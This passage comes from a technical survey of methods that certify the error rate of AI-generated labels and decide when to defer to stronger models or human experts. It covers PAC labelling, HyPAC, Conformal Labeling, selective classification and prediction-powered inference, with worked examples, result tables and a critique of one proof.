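Here $\theta$ is the router's parameters, $N$ is the number of training articles, and $\ell_i$ and $U_i$ are the loss and uncertainty resulting from the router's choice for article $i$. The function $\sigma$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and $\tau$ controls how gradual the rise is. An article far below the threshold counts almost fully, one at the threshold counts half, and one far above it hardly counts.

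There is no explicit formula for $u$, but its slope follows from the fact that $L$ must stay equal to $\varepsilon$ when $\theta$ changes:

$$\frac{du}{d\theta}=-\frac{\partial L/\partial\theta}{\partial L/\partial u}$$

If a change to the router adds mistakes below the threshold, the threshold has to fall by an amount that depends on how quickly losses accumulate near it. Training then increases the smoothed saving, which is the average of the $\sigma$ terms. A mistake on an article far above the threshold has almost no effect on this training, whereas training for accuracy would count it like any other mistake.

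Once the router is trained, the group applies ordinary PAC labelling to the labels the router selects. The guarantee holds even if the router is bad, as long as the group stops changing it before drawing the audit sample. If the same expert labels were used to train the router and to run the audit, the ideal threshold would depend on the sample, and the proof would no longer work.

On the political leaning of articles, two language models saved 14% and 8% when used separately, and the router raised the saving to 42%. But the router also learns new uncertainty scores, which could account for the whole increase, since GPT-4o alone could in principle save 67% with perfect scores. Training new scores for GPT-4o alone would show how much the routing contributes.

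The articles used to train the router also need expert labels. In a dataset of 10,000 articles, every 100 labels bought only for training reduce the saving by one percentage point. Increasing the saving from 14% to 42% saves another 2,800 expert labels, so a router trained on a few hundred would keep most of that gain, while one that needed 3,000 would use more labels than it saved. For a small dataset, the training labels could easily cancel the gain.

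### Deciding when a model should think longer

The same threshold can divide work between two models without involving a person. Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer, which improves accuracy on hard problems but wastes tokens on easy ones. In *PAC Reasoning* (2025), a fast model answers every question first, and a reasoning model takes over when the fast model's uncertainty is at or above a threshold.

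The reasoning model takes the place of the expert, so the guarantee limits how much worse the combined system is than the reasoning model alone. In the experiments with right-or-wrong answers, a loss occurs only if the reasoning model is right and the fast one is wrong. Questions that both get wrong don't count as losses, so the guarantee doesn't limit the share of wrong answers.

On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, a system combining the fast and reasoning versions of Qwen3-4B, a small open model from 2025, met a 3% target on average. The reasoning model answered 21% of the test questions, and the system saved 38% of the tokens. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, the target was 8%, the reasoning model answered 23% of the questions, and the system saved 23% of the tokens. These figures exclude the audit.

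The experiments also included a fixed threshold of 0.05. On ZebraLogic, with a score based on token probabilities, this threshold kept the loss to 0.6%, below the allowed 8%. But it sent 77% of the puzzles to the reasoning model after the fast model had already answered all of them, so the system used 35% more tokens than the reasoning model would have used alone. On MATH-500, with the model's stated confidence as the score, the same threshold gave an average loss of 3.5%, which exceeded the target.

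The guarantee requires the loss to stay within the target in 95% of runs, which is stronger than requiring an average below the target. With the score based on token probabilities, the loss on the test questions stayed within the target in 89 of 100 runs on MATH-500 and 85 of 100 on ZebraLogic. Some of the misses reflect chance differences between small test sets, but the margin was also too small for a guarantee about future questions. On MATH-500, the procedure made 600 draws from a pool of 300 questions and obtained an answer on about half of the draws. The normal-approximation bound accounts for the randomness of those draws, but not for the random selection of the 300 questions in the pool. The two contribute about equally to the variance, so the true chance of failure at the critical threshold is about 12%. The revised version of *PAC Reasoning* acknowledges that extra draws from the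 same pool can't fix this.

A margin that is somewhat too small is still much better than none. When the researchers used no margin and chose the largest threshold whose average loss in the audit was within the target, only 36 of 100 runs succeeded on MATH-500, and none succeeded on ZebraLogic.

### Adding a person as the third source

*HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, February 2026) divides questions among a fast model, a reasoning model and a person, using one uncertainty score and two thresholds. The fast model answers questions with scores up to $u_1$, the reasoning model answers those with scores between $u_1$ and $u_2$, and a person answers the rest. The method computes an upper confidence bound on the error for many pairs of thresholds, then picks the cheapest pair whose bound is at most $\varepsilon$.

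A model's answer counts as the number of tokens it generates, and a person's as 32,768 tokens, the most a model was allowed to write. The researchers compared HyPAC with PAC labelling, using either the fast or the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B, and set both targets to 5%. They had to adapt PAC labelling slightly by setting the threshold on one part of each dataset and applying it to the rest. The table gives the reduction in tokens compared with having a person answer everything.

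| Benchmark | HyPAC | PAC labelling, fast model | PAC labelling, reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 49.4% | 49.0% | 40.7% |
| MATH-500 | 78.5% | 70.9% | 67.2% |
| MATH-L5 (harder mathematics) | 72.6% | 63.0% | 43.5% |
| ZebraLogic | 46.1% | 43.8% | 45.4% |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 86.5% | 62.1% | 75.3% |

HyPAC performed best on all five benchmarks, though only by a small margin on MMLU-Redux and ZebraLogic. Its results also varied less. On MATH-500, the standard deviation over 100 runs was 4.7 percentage points, compared with 12.0 and 16.7 for the two versions of PAC labelling.

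Zeng and colleagues count costs only on the test questions, so none of these percentages is comparable with the savings of Candès and colleagues, who count the expert labels used in the audit. For MATH-500, Zeng and colleagues set aside 300 of the 500 questions for the audit and obtained the correct answer for each with probability 0.9, or about 270 expert labels in total. If HyPAC cut the cost of the 230 questions without expert labels by 78.5%, the reduction over the whole dataset would be about 36%, not counting the cost of the models' answers in the audit. The audit would reduce the savings far less on a much larger dataset.

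A larger audit would also reduce the need for people. The reasoning model gets 96.0% of MATH-500 right, so it could answer every question and stay within the target. But 12 mistakes in a sample of 300 give an upper bound of about 5.9% on its error rate, which is too high to certify using it for every question.

The assumed price of a human answer is also unrealistic. It is set at 32,768 tokens, which cost about 4 cents at the rate quoted in *PAC Reasoning* ($1.26 per million output tokens). That is too little to hire a mathematician for one problem. An answer from the reasoning model costs just under a cent. If a person's answer costs a dollar or more, almost all the savings come from raising the upper threshold, and the choice of model for the questions below it has little effect on them. A group paying that much could use PAC labelling with the better model alone and lose very little of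 the savings.

With weaker models, the savings can disappear. On ZebraLogic, a pair of models based on Llama 3.1 solved only 13.2% and 34.8% of the puzzles, and HyPAC cost 20% more than having a person solve them all. The paper's cost formula can't give a total higher than the cost of using a person throughout, because it counts only the source that finally answers each question, and a person is the most expensive source. The reported costs presumably also include the tokens the models generated before a question went to a person. Across that pair and a larger one based on Qwen2.5, HyPAC was the cheapest method in seven of ten comparisons.

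The average errors in these experiments were below 5%, but the guarantee applies to individual runs. On MMLU-Redux, HyPAC's error averaged 4.09% with a standard deviation of 0.94 points. If the errors are roughly normally distributed, about one run in six exceeded 5%. In a separate comparison of bounds, Zeng and colleagues found that the normal approximation, which they used for their main results, sometimes let the 95th percentile of the loss exceed the target. Among the bounds that are valid for small samples, the betting bound saved the most.

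### A gap in HyPAC's proof

The proof for a single threshold requires that the error never falls as the threshold rises. Zeng and colleagues claim that this also holds for each of their two thresholds. It holds for $u_2$, because raising $u_2$ replaces a person's answers, which count as correct, with a model's. It may not be true of $u_1$, because raising $u_1$ replaces the reasoning model's answers with the fast model's, and the proof assumes that the reasoning model is at least as accurate as the fast one at every level of uncertainty.

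Higher overall accuracy doesn't imply this. Suppose the fast model gets 1% of the easiest questions wrong and the reasoning model, by overcomplicating them, gets 2% wrong. Moving those questions to the fast model would lower the error. This step therefore requires an assumption about the quality of the models, although the paper describes its guarantee as free of such assumptions.

Choosing among pairs of thresholds creates a more serious problem. With a single threshold, the search can reach an unsafe score only if the bound at the lowest unsafe score is too low, so only that bound matters. Two pairs may have no natural order, because one can have a higher $u_1$ and the other a higher $u_2$. A search for the cheapest pair can therefore reach an unsafe pair by several routes, each with its own chance of a bound that is too low.

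Here is an example in which the error does rise with each threshold. Take 10,000 articles sorted by uncertainty, with possible thresholds after the first 4,000 and the first 6,000. The fast model makes 501 mistakes on the first 4,000. The reasoning model makes none there, but 501 on the next 2,000, where the fast model does no better. With a 5% target, it is safe to let the reasoning model label the first 4,000 and give the expert the rest. Two cheaper policies are just over the limit:

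- the fast model labels the first 4,000 and the expert labels the rest
- the reasoning model labels the first 6,000 and the expert labels the rest

With 500 draws and the exact binomial bound, each of these policies has a 3.4% chance of passing by luck. Their mistakes are on different articles, so the chance that at least one passes is nearly the sum of their separate chances, and the search picks an unsafe policy about 6.7% of the time. That is more than the 5% the guarantee allows, even though the bound is valid for each pair. With the normal approximation, the error rate of the search rises to about 16%, compared with 8.5% for a single threshold.

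The published proof is meant to avoid this by having the pairs tested in a fixed order, from the largest thresholds to the smallest, until one passes. It relies on the claim that an error can occur only at the first unsafe pair tested, but if that pair correctly fails, the next may also be unsafe and may pass by luck. Bounds that are valid for each pair separately don't rule this out.

The gap may matter less in practice than in the example, because two versions of the same model tend to miss many of the same questions. The bounds for different pairs will therefore often be too low at the same time, which leaves fewer separate chances of failure. How much the search raises the failure rate on real data depends on the models and the grid of thresholds.

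The revised version of *PAC Reasoning*, by largely the same group of researchers, notes that the error can rise or fall as $u_1$ rises, and offers a simple repair. The user lists the pairs to test before seeing any audit results, starting with the policy that sends everything to the expert, rather than searching over all pairs. The method tests the pairs in that order, stops at the first one whose bound exceeds the target, and uses the one before it. It can select an unsafe pair only if the first unsafe pair on the list passes the test, which happens with probability at most $\alpha$. This guarantee holds even if the error doesn't rise along the list.

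However, the user has to guess a good order for the threshold pairs. A list that raises both thresholds together may stop early because of the fast model's mistakes, even though raising only $u_2$ would have saved more. The user could instead keep the full search and apply a Bonferroni correction. With 5,000 pairs, that would raise the constant in the normal-approximation bound from 1.645 to about 4.26 and make the margin 2.6 times as wide. The guarantee would hold with either method, but the savings would probably be smaller than in the HyPAC experiments.

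## The case for certifying only the labels that are kept

A dataset can meet a 5% error target even if every AI label in it is wrong. Suppose a model labels 500 of 10,000 articles and gets all 500 wrong, while an expert correctly labels the other 9,500. The average error is exactly 5%, so these are valid PAC labels. But anyone who relies on one of the 500 gets a wrong label, however accurate the labels on the other articles are.

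Huang and colleagues therefore limit the error among the AI labels the user keeps. Their case is strongest when nobody will label the remaining articles. A group that wants 5,000 labelled articles to train a classifier may not care which 5,000 it gets. It can keep the model's most reliable labels, drop the other articles and pay the expert only for an audit. PAC labelling doesn't allow this, because its labels meet the target only once the expert has labelled every article above the threshold.

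The limit also matters when a dataset mixes different kinds of articles. The model labels the articles with low uncertainty scores, and those may be mostly of one kind, such as openly partisan opinion pieces. A colleague who later studies only opinion pieces would then work almost entirely with AI labels.

### How many of the model's labels are wrong

Expert labels count as correct, so every measured mistake in a PAC-labelled dataset is in an AI label. The error among the AI labels is therefore the dataset's error divided by the share of items the model labelled.

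For the political leaning of articles, Candès and colleagues report an error of 4.10% and a saving of 13.8%. Dividing the error by the saving gives an error rate of about 30% among the AI labels that were kept. This is only approximate, because the saving is an average over 1,000 runs, while the error is the level that 95% of the runs stayed below. A run with an unusually high error probably had a high threshold too, and so kept more AI labels than average. If its saving was also at the 95th percentile, about 19%, the result is 21%. In such a run, between a fifth and a third of the GPT-4o labels that were kept were probably wrong.

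The same calculation works for the other tasks. The last column below uses the fixed cutoffs that Candès and colleagues tested for comparison. These cutoffs involve no sampling, so the division is exact apart from rounding.

| Task | Model's error on all items | Error among AI labels, PAC labelling | Error among AI labels with confidence above 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political leaning | 37.7% | 21–30% | 13% |
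| Global warming | 24.8% | 14–16% | 3% |
| Misinformation | 18.6% | 15–21% | 4% |
| ImageNet | 21.7% | 8% | 4% |

On misinformation, the AI labels in the finished dataset were about as unreliable as GPT-4o's labels in general. The labels with confidence above 95% were much more accurate, but they covered less than 3% of the texts. On political leaning, 13% of even the most confident labels were wrong, so a 5% limit on the error rate among kept AI labels would have left very few.

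Huang and colleagues measured this error by running PAC labelling on their tasks, with a target of at most 5% error across the whole dataset. When CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images to text, labelled ImageNet, 12.9% of the AI labels in the final dataset were wrong. When Qwen3-32B, an open language model, labelled the multiple-choice questions of MMLU, 6.9% of the AI labels were wrong. PAC labelling still met its target on average, because these mistakes made up between 4% and 5% of each dataset.

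Limiting errors to 5% of the kept labels is much stricter than limiting them to 5% of the whole dataset. On ImageNet, the stricter limit reduced the share of images that CLIP labelled from about 37% to 16%, and the remaining mistakes amounted to only 0.8% of the dataset. A group that plans to have an expert label everything else would pay for far more accuracy than a 5% dataset target requires.

PAC labelling gives some protection for the AI labels. Whenever the dataset meets its error target, the error rate among the AI labels is at most the target divided by the share of the dataset that the AI labelled. If the target is 5% and the AI labelled 13.8% of the dataset, that limit is 36%. But the group can't choose the limit in advance and learns it only at the end.

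### Testing each label against known mistakes

Huang and colleagues' method, Conformal Labeling, starts with an audit sample of $m$ articles drawn at random from the $n$ in the dataset. An expert labels the sample, and the group picks out the $m_0$ articles that the model got wrong.

The group then tests the model's label for each of the other $n-m$ articles. The null hypothesis, which is the assumption that stands unless there is evidence against it, is that the label is wrong. The evidence comes from comparing the article's uncertainty score with the scores of the known mistakes:

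$$p_j = \frac{1 + \text{number of known mistakes with a lower score than article } j}{m_0 + 1}$$

If the label of article $j$ is also wrong, its score is just one more score of a mistake, and it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The probability that $p_j$ is 0.05 or less is then at most 5%. A small p-value means that the model was less uncertain about this article than about almost all the articles it is known to have got wrong. (The published formula multiplies the 1 by a random number between 0 and 1, which makes the test slightly less cautious, and it has a similar rule for tied scores.)

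The Benjamini–Hochberg rule, a standard method from 1995 for running many tests at once, sets the p-value cutoff according to how many labels pass. A fixed cutoff of 0.05 would let through about 5% of the wrong labels, and if most labels were wrong, these could outnumber the right ones that passed. Suppose the group keeps $k$ labels, all with p-values of at most $t$. Even if all $n-m$ labels were wrong, only about $t(n-m)$ of them would pass. The rule keeps as many labels as it can while this number is at most $\varepsilon k$.

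It is very cautious with a good model, because it allows for the possibility that every label is wrong. ResNet-34, a smaller relative of ResNet-152, mislabels 26.7% of ImageNet. With a target of 10%, the plain rule gave an error of only 2.6% among the kept labels, and it kept less than half of the correct ones. Huang and colleagues correct for this by estimating the share of wrong labels from the audit as $(m_0+1)/(m+1)$. The group sorts the p-values and finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest satisfies

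$$p_{(k)} \le \varepsilon \cdot \frac{k}{n-m} \cdot \frac{m+1}{m_0+1}$$

It keeps those $k$ labels. On ImageNet, the correction raised the error among ResNet-34's kept labels to 9.8%, just under the target, and raised the share of correct labels kept from 45% to 79%.

### An example with ten articles

Suppose the expert has audited 19 articles and found three mistakes, with uncertainty scores of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.70. Ten articles remain, and the target is 10%. The correction factor is $20/4 = 5$, so the limit for keeping $k$ labels is $0.10 \times k/10 \times 5 = 0.05k$.

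| Uncertainty score | Articles | p-value | Labels kept up to here | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.30 | 6 | 0.25 | 6 | 0.30 |
| 0.30 to 0.50 | 2 | 0.50 | 8 | 0.40 |
| 0.50 to 0.70 | 1 | 0.75 | 9 | 0.45 |
| Above 0.70 | 1 | 1.00 | 10 | 0.50 |

Only the first row has a p-value within its limit, so the group keeps six labels. Without the correction factor, the limit for six labels would be 0.06 and the group would keep none.

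The formula simplifies considerably. If $a$ is the number of known mistakes with lower scores than the last label kept, substituting the p-value cancels $m_0+1$ and leaves

$$\frac{a+1}{m+1}\cdot\frac{n-m}{k} \le \varepsilon$$

The left side is an ordinary estimate of the error rate among the kept labels. It is the number of mistakes the audit found below the cutoff, plus one, scaled up to the unaudited articles and divided by the number of labels kept. The estimate is 8.3% for six labels and 12.5% for eight. The added one is its only safety margin, whereas PAC labelling adds a margin for sampling error.

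Conformal Labeling also uses the largest $k$ that passes, even if smaller values fail. In the example, keeping four labels fails because the p-value of 0.25 is above the limit of 0.20, but keeping six passes. Huang and colleagues compared their method with a simpler search that stops as soon as the error in the audit exceeds the target. On ImageNet with a 5% target, the simpler search kept 63% of ResNet-34's correct labels and Conformal Labeling kept 72%. A single early mistake can stop the simpler search, because it is a large fraction of the few labels kept so far.

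### Results on images, exam questions and mathematics

Huang and colleagues repeated each experiment 1,000 times. The table shows some of the averages, and its shares exclude the audited items. MedMCQA contains questions from medical entrance exams.

| Dataset | Model | Model's error | Target | Labels kept | Error among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | CLIP | 40.4% | 10% | 29.9% | 9.8% |
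| ImageNet | DenseNet-161 | 22.9% | 10% | 72.8% | 10.0% |
| MedMCQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 40.4% | 10% | 21.1% | 9.9% |
| MedMCQA | Llama-3.1-70B | 28.9% | 10% | 55.2% | 9.9% |
| MMLU | Qwen3-32B | 21.4% | 10% | 72.4% | 10.0% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 6.6% | 5% | 93.1% | 4.9% |
| MATH-500 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 6.2% | 5% | 47.6% | 4.8% |
| MATH-L5 | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 4.3% | 5% | 97.8% | 4.1% |
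| HumanEval+ | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 2.3% | 5% | 100% | 2.4% |

In every row, the average error is at or below the target, and it is well below only where the model was already good enough. The number of labels kept depends on the uncertainty scores as well as on accuracy. CLIP on ImageNet and the small Llama model on MedMCQA have the same error rate, but the method kept 30% of CLIP's labels and 21% of Llama's. On MATH-500, the DeepSeek model is slightly more accurate than Qwen3-4B-Instruct, yet the method kept only half as many of its answers.

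The last two rows are weak evidence about the method, because both models already met the target and the right policy was to keep everything. Qwen3-4B-Instruct also came close to the target on MATH-500. The researchers audited 300 of the 500 problems, which left 200 with about 13 wrong answers. The method dropped about 14 answers, of which four were wrong and ten were right. The 300 expert labels mainly served to confirm that the model was good, and selecting which labels to keep made very little difference.

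Huang and colleagues also tested whether the kept labels are useful for training. They trained classifiers on 2,000 artificial data points, had them label 18,000 more with a 10% target, and retrained them with the kept labels included. A nearest-neighbour classifier improved from 64.9% to 69.6% accuracy, a small neural network from 65.7% to 68.3%, and a model built from decision trees from 59.8% to 60.1%. The audit used another 2,000 expert labels, which went into neither training set. The experiment doesn't show whether adding those to the original 2,000 instead would have worked better.

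### What happens in a single run

Conformal Labeling guarantees the false labelling rate, which is an average over all the audit samples and datasets the group might have drawn. For a given audit, the Benjamini–Hochberg theorem limits the expected share of wrong labels to $\varepsilon$ times the share of unaudited labels that are wrong, times the correction factor. If the model's error rate is $\pi$, averaging over all audits gives

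$$\text{false labelling rate} \le \varepsilon\,\pi\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{m+1}{m_0+1}\right] = \varepsilon\left[1-(1-\pi)^{m+1}\right] \le \varepsilon$$

This proof requires the audited and unaudited articles to come from the same source, which a random draw ensures.

In any one run, the share of wrong labels can be higher than the target. For Qwen3-32B on MMLU, with a target of 10%, Huang and colleagues found that 48% of runs exceeded it when the audit covered 1,000 questions. A larger audit doesn't lower this percentage. It makes the overshoot smaller:

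| Audited questions | Runs above the 10% target | Error that 90% of runs stayed below |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42% | 21.4% |
| 50 | 45% | 15.7% |
| 100 | 46% | 13.9% |
| 1,000 | 48% | 11.4% |

This is expected of a method with almost no safety margin. A company that runs thousands of labelling jobs may reasonably care about the average, but a research group that labels one dataset gets roughly even odds of meeting its target and, if the audit was large, some assurance that it won't miss by much.

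The problem is clearest when the audit finds no mistakes. With no known mistakes to compare against, the p-values are random numbers and the uncertainty scores have no effect. The correction factor is $m+1$, and the method keeps every label once $\varepsilon(m+1)$ reaches 1. For a 5% target, this takes only 19 correct labels, compared with 59 for PAC labelling. If the model's true error rate were 10%, an audit of 19 articles would find no mistakes 13.5% of the time, and the group would then keep all the labels at twice the target error rate.

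Huang and colleagues tested this case with the DeepSeek model on the 164 programming problems in HumanEval+. The model answered one problem wrong, an error rate of 0.61%. With a 1% target and an audit of 100 problems, the method kept all 64 remaining answers whenever the audit found no mistake. Those 64 then always included the wrong answer, so their error rate was 1/64, or 1.56%. The guarantee still held on average, because in about 61% of runs the audit sample included the wrong answer and the remaining answers were all correct.

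### Expected, marginal and high-probability limits

Some related methods limit the marginal rate instead, which is the expected number of wrong labels kept divided by the expected number of labels kept. The difference matters when the number of kept labels varies a lot between runs. Suppose a method keeps 100 labels in half of its runs and 1,900 in the other half, and 40 of the kept labels are wrong each time. The marginal rate is 40/1,000, or 4%. But the error is 40% in the small runs and about 2% in the large ones, so the false labelling rate is their average, about 21%.

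Huang and colleagues prefer the false labelling rate partly for this reason. They also point out that if all of a model's labels are wrong, the marginal rate is 100% for any method that ever keeps a label. The false labelling rate can still be 5% or less if the method keeps nothing in at least 95% of runs. This protection is rather weak, because every label kept in the other runs is wrong. On large datasets with large audits, the two rates are nearly the same.

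A high-probability limit is more useful to a group that labels only one dataset. In the five-band example, with a 5% target error rate for the kept labels and an audit sample of 500 articles that mirrors the dataset, Conformal Labeling would keep about 72% of the unaudited labels, with roughly even odds that their error rate meets the target. If the group instead chose a single uncertainty cutoff in advance and used the exact binomial bound, it could keep only about 60%, but with 95% confidence that their error rate meets the target.

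PAC labelling can search for the best cutoff without a statistical correction for trying many of them, because its error never falls as the cutoff is loosened to keep more AI labels. The error among the kept labels is an average over only those labels, so it falls whenever the newly added labels are more accurate than the ones already kept. Methods that limit this error with high probability therefore need another way to account for trying many cutoffs.

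### Selective classification

The idea of letting a classifier decline to answer is about as old as machine learning. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) added a guarantee for modern image classifiers. It defines selective risk as the expected loss on the items a model answers, and gives an algorithm that finds a confidence cutoff that keeps this risk below a target with high probability.

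The algorithm sorts the audited items by confidence and runs a binary search for the cutoff. It tests the middle cutoff, moves to a more lenient one if the exact binomial bound is below the target or a stricter one if not, and repeats. With 5,000 audited items this takes 13 tests, so each test is allowed a thirteenth of the total failure probability. Testing every possible cutoff would require dividing the total by 5,000.

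On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, their classifier was right 93.5% of the time. With a target error rate of 1% and a 0.1% allowed probability of exceeding it, the classifier labelled 78.6% of the test images and got 0.9% of those wrong. On ImageNet, a model could label nearly 60% of the images with a guaranteed error of at most 2%, counting an answer as right if the correct category was among the model's five best guesses.

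In Huang and colleagues' comparison, their method, Conformal Labeling, kept more labels than a version of this one: 65% against 58% for ResNet-34 on ImageNet, and 93% against 44% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct on MATH-500. Some of the difference is due to the older method's stronger guarantee, since it was set to keep within its limit in at least 80% of runs, while Conformal Labeling was set only to keep the average within a limit.

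### Labelling in rounds

Commercial systems such as Amazon's SageMaker Ground Truth train a model as they label. They train it on a few human labels, let it label the items it is most confident about, ask people to label some of the rest, and then retrain it. *Promises and Pitfalls of Threshold-based Auto-labeling* (Vishwakarma, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gave the first theoretical analysis of such systems. It too measures the error only among the machine-labelled items.

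A poor model can label a lot of data accurately. In one example, the two classes form concentric circles and the model can only separate them with a straight line, so even the best line is wrong half the time. But a line can be reliable for points far out on one side. Once the system has labelled and removed those points, it can fit a new line to label points in another part of the circle. With a 1% error limit, the system eventually labelled almost all the points, whereas one well-trained line with a confidence cutoff could label only about a quarter.

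Vishwakarma and colleagues also found that the system labelled more images when it had more validation data, the human-labelled items it uses to set its cutoffs. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 categories, with a target error rate of 10%, the system labelled nothing with 2,000 validation images, 10% of the images with 6,000, and 32% with 10,000. When they removed the safety margin, the system labelled 44% with 10,000 validation images, but 13.4% of those labels were wrong.

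These numbers overstate how many validation images the method needs. The experiments set a separate cutoff for each category, so 2,000 validation images gave only about ten per category, too few to certify anything at 10%. A single cutoff for all categories would need far fewer images, but some categories could then have much higher error rates than others.

Conformal Labeling doesn't transfer directly to systems that label in rounds. When Huang and colleagues used it to set the cutoffs in such a system, 5.6% of the machine labels were wrong, against a target of 5%. The expected error can be within the target in each round but exceed it when the rounds are combined.

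### AI judges that can decline to answer

Developers often use a language model to judge which of two answers a person would prefer. The expert label is the preference of a human annotator, or of the majority if there are several. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents a method that keeps only the verdicts in which the model is confident. With high probability, the kept verdicts agree with the human preference at least as often as the user specified.

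They test cutoffs in a fixed order, from strictest to most lenient, and stop at the first failure. As in the repair for HyPAC, this removes the need to correct for testing several cutoffs. However, enough verdicts have to meet the first cutoff. With a 10% error target and a 10% failure probability, a cutoff met by fewer than 22 verdicts fails the test even if none of them is an error.

The method can also use several judges in turn, starting with a cheap model and moving to a stronger one when the cheap model's confidence is below a cutoff. The experiments used Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in that order, and set the cutoffs with 500 human-labelled comparisons. The table shows the share of verdicts kept and the share of 1,000 runs that reached the required agreement. The alternative used GPT-4 alone, with the most lenient cutoff that met the target in the sample and no added margin.

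| Task | Required agreement | *Trust or Escalate*: kept | Runs that succeeded | GPT-4 without a margin: kept | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Chatbot answers | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% | 60.9% | 54.4% |

Without a margin, about half the runs failed, much as they did for Conformal Labeling on MMLU. With a margin, about 91% succeeded, consistent with the allowed failure probability of 10%, and the share of verdicts kept hardly changed. The two methods also used different judges and confidence scores, so the margin doesn't account for all of the improvement. Still, the result suggests that when the scores are good, a high-probability guarantee can be met without discarding many more labels.

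Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, argue that such guarantees still reject too many verdicts, and limit the marginal rate instead. With a 10% target, their method picks the most lenient cutoff at which the number of mistakes among the kept verdicts in the sample, plus one, is at most 10% of the number kept. Conformal Labeling uses almost the same estimate. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, *SCOPE*'s average error was between 9.7% and 9.9%, so many individual splits probably exceeded 10%.

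A few months later, the same researchers returned to a high-probability limit in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026). In their method, a model judges whether an answer to a factual question is correct. If the model is too uncertain, it searches the web and tries again. If it is still too uncertain, it leaves the question to a person. With a 20% error target, a 14-billion-parameter model settled about 45% of the questions in one trivia dataset without a search.

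This method has two cutoffs and picks the pair that keeps the most verdicts, so it has the same difficulty as HyPAC. The paper acknowledges this and also reports results with a Bonferroni correction. With 1,000 different scores at each stage, there would be a million pairs, and certifying a 20% limit with the correction would take at least 76 verdicts without a mistake, instead of 14.

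## The case for correcting the estimate instead of the labels

PAC labelling and Conformal Labeling both limit the share of wrong labels, but many researchers never look at an individual label again. A political scientist may want only the share of left-leaning articles or a regression coefficient, and a developer may want a model's score on a test. Wrong labels matter to them only if they cause error in the final number. A fairly small random sample is enough to estimate that error and subtract it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues named this approach prediction-powered inference in 2023.

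The idea predates its current name. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that survey statisticians know the basic formula as the difference estimator. They used it to combine a small survey with easily obtained information about everyone who wasn't surveyed. The quality of that information has changed since then.

### Estimating a share from 500 expert labels

Take the 10,000 articles again, with the model that mislabels 12.7% of them. The group now wants only the share that lean left, so confusing centre with right does no harm. It draws 500 articles at random and has the expert label them:

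| | Expert: left | Expert: not left |
|---|---|---|
| Model: left | 160 | 40 |
| Model: not left | 10 | 290 |

The expert labels 170 of the 500 articles left-leaning (34%), and the model labels 200 (40%). The model labels 41% of the other 9,500 articles left-leaning. Since the model was 6 points too high in the sample, the group subtracts 6 points from 41% and gets 35%.

In general, with $n$ articles and expert labels for a random $m$ of them, the estimate is

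$$\hat{\theta} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n-m}\sum_{\text{unlabelled}} \hat{Y}_j}_{\text{average prediction}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{\text{labelled}} (Y_i-\hat{Y}_i)}_{\text{average correction}}$$

where $Y$ is 1 if the expert calls the article left and 0 otherwise, and $\hat{Y}$ is the same for the model. Because the sample is random, the model's average prediction has the same expected value in both groups of articles. The two cancel, and the expected value of the estimate is the average expert label, however bad the model is.

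A bad model makes the estimate less precise. The two parts come from different articles, so their variances add:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\theta}) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat{Y})}{n-m} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y-\hat{Y})}{m}$$

The first term of the variance is small because it averages over 9,500 articles. The second depends on how much the model's mistakes vary, and here it is less than half the variance the group would get from the 500 expert labels alone. But if the predictions were unrelated to the true labels, the variance of $Y-\hat{Y}$ would be the variance of $Y$ plus that of $\hat{Y}$, and the group would get a better estimate without the predictions.

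### The tuning weight

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, deal with this by giving the predictions a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat{\theta}_\lambda = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{\text{labelled}} Y_i + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{n-m}\sum_{\text{unlabelled}}\hat{Y}_j - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{\text{labelled}}\hat{Y}_i\right)$$

A weight of 1 gives the estimate above, and a weight of 0 ignores the model. The bracket is zero on average, so any fixed weight leaves the estimate unbiased, and the group can pick the one with the smallest variance. The variance is a quadratic function of $\lambda$, with its minimum at

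$$\lambda^* = \left(1-\frac{m}{n}\right)\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y,\hat{Y})}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat{Y})}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat{\theta}_{\lambda^*}) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}{m}\left[1-\left(1-\frac{m}{n}\right)\rho^2\right]$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between expert and predicted labels. The square bracket can't be larger than 1, so with the right weight the predictions never hurt. In the example, the correlation is 0.79 and the best weight is about 0.72.

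| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 predicted labels, no correction | 41.0% | 40.0–41.9% |
| 500 expert labels alone | 34.0% | 29.8–38.2% |
| Prediction-powered, weight 1 | 35.0% | 32.1–37.9% |
| Prediction-powered, weight 0.72 | 34.7% | 32.1–37.4% |

The first interval is the narrowest and almost certainly wrong, because it accounts for sampling error but not for the model's tendency to label too many articles as left-leaning. The last is about as precise as an interval based on 1,230 expert labels and no model. All four intervals are for the wider population that the articles came from, and rely on the normal approximation. A group that cared only about its own 10,000 articles could narrow the last three slightly.

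The same correction works for regression coefficients and other quantities that minimise an average loss. The group computes the average loss with predicted labels, adds the average change in loss when expert labels replace predicted ones in the sample, and finds the coefficient that minimises the total. The original method had to test every candidate value of the coefficient separately, which was infeasible for a logistic regression with more than two or three variables. Angelopoulos and colleagues replaced that search with a standard optimisation.

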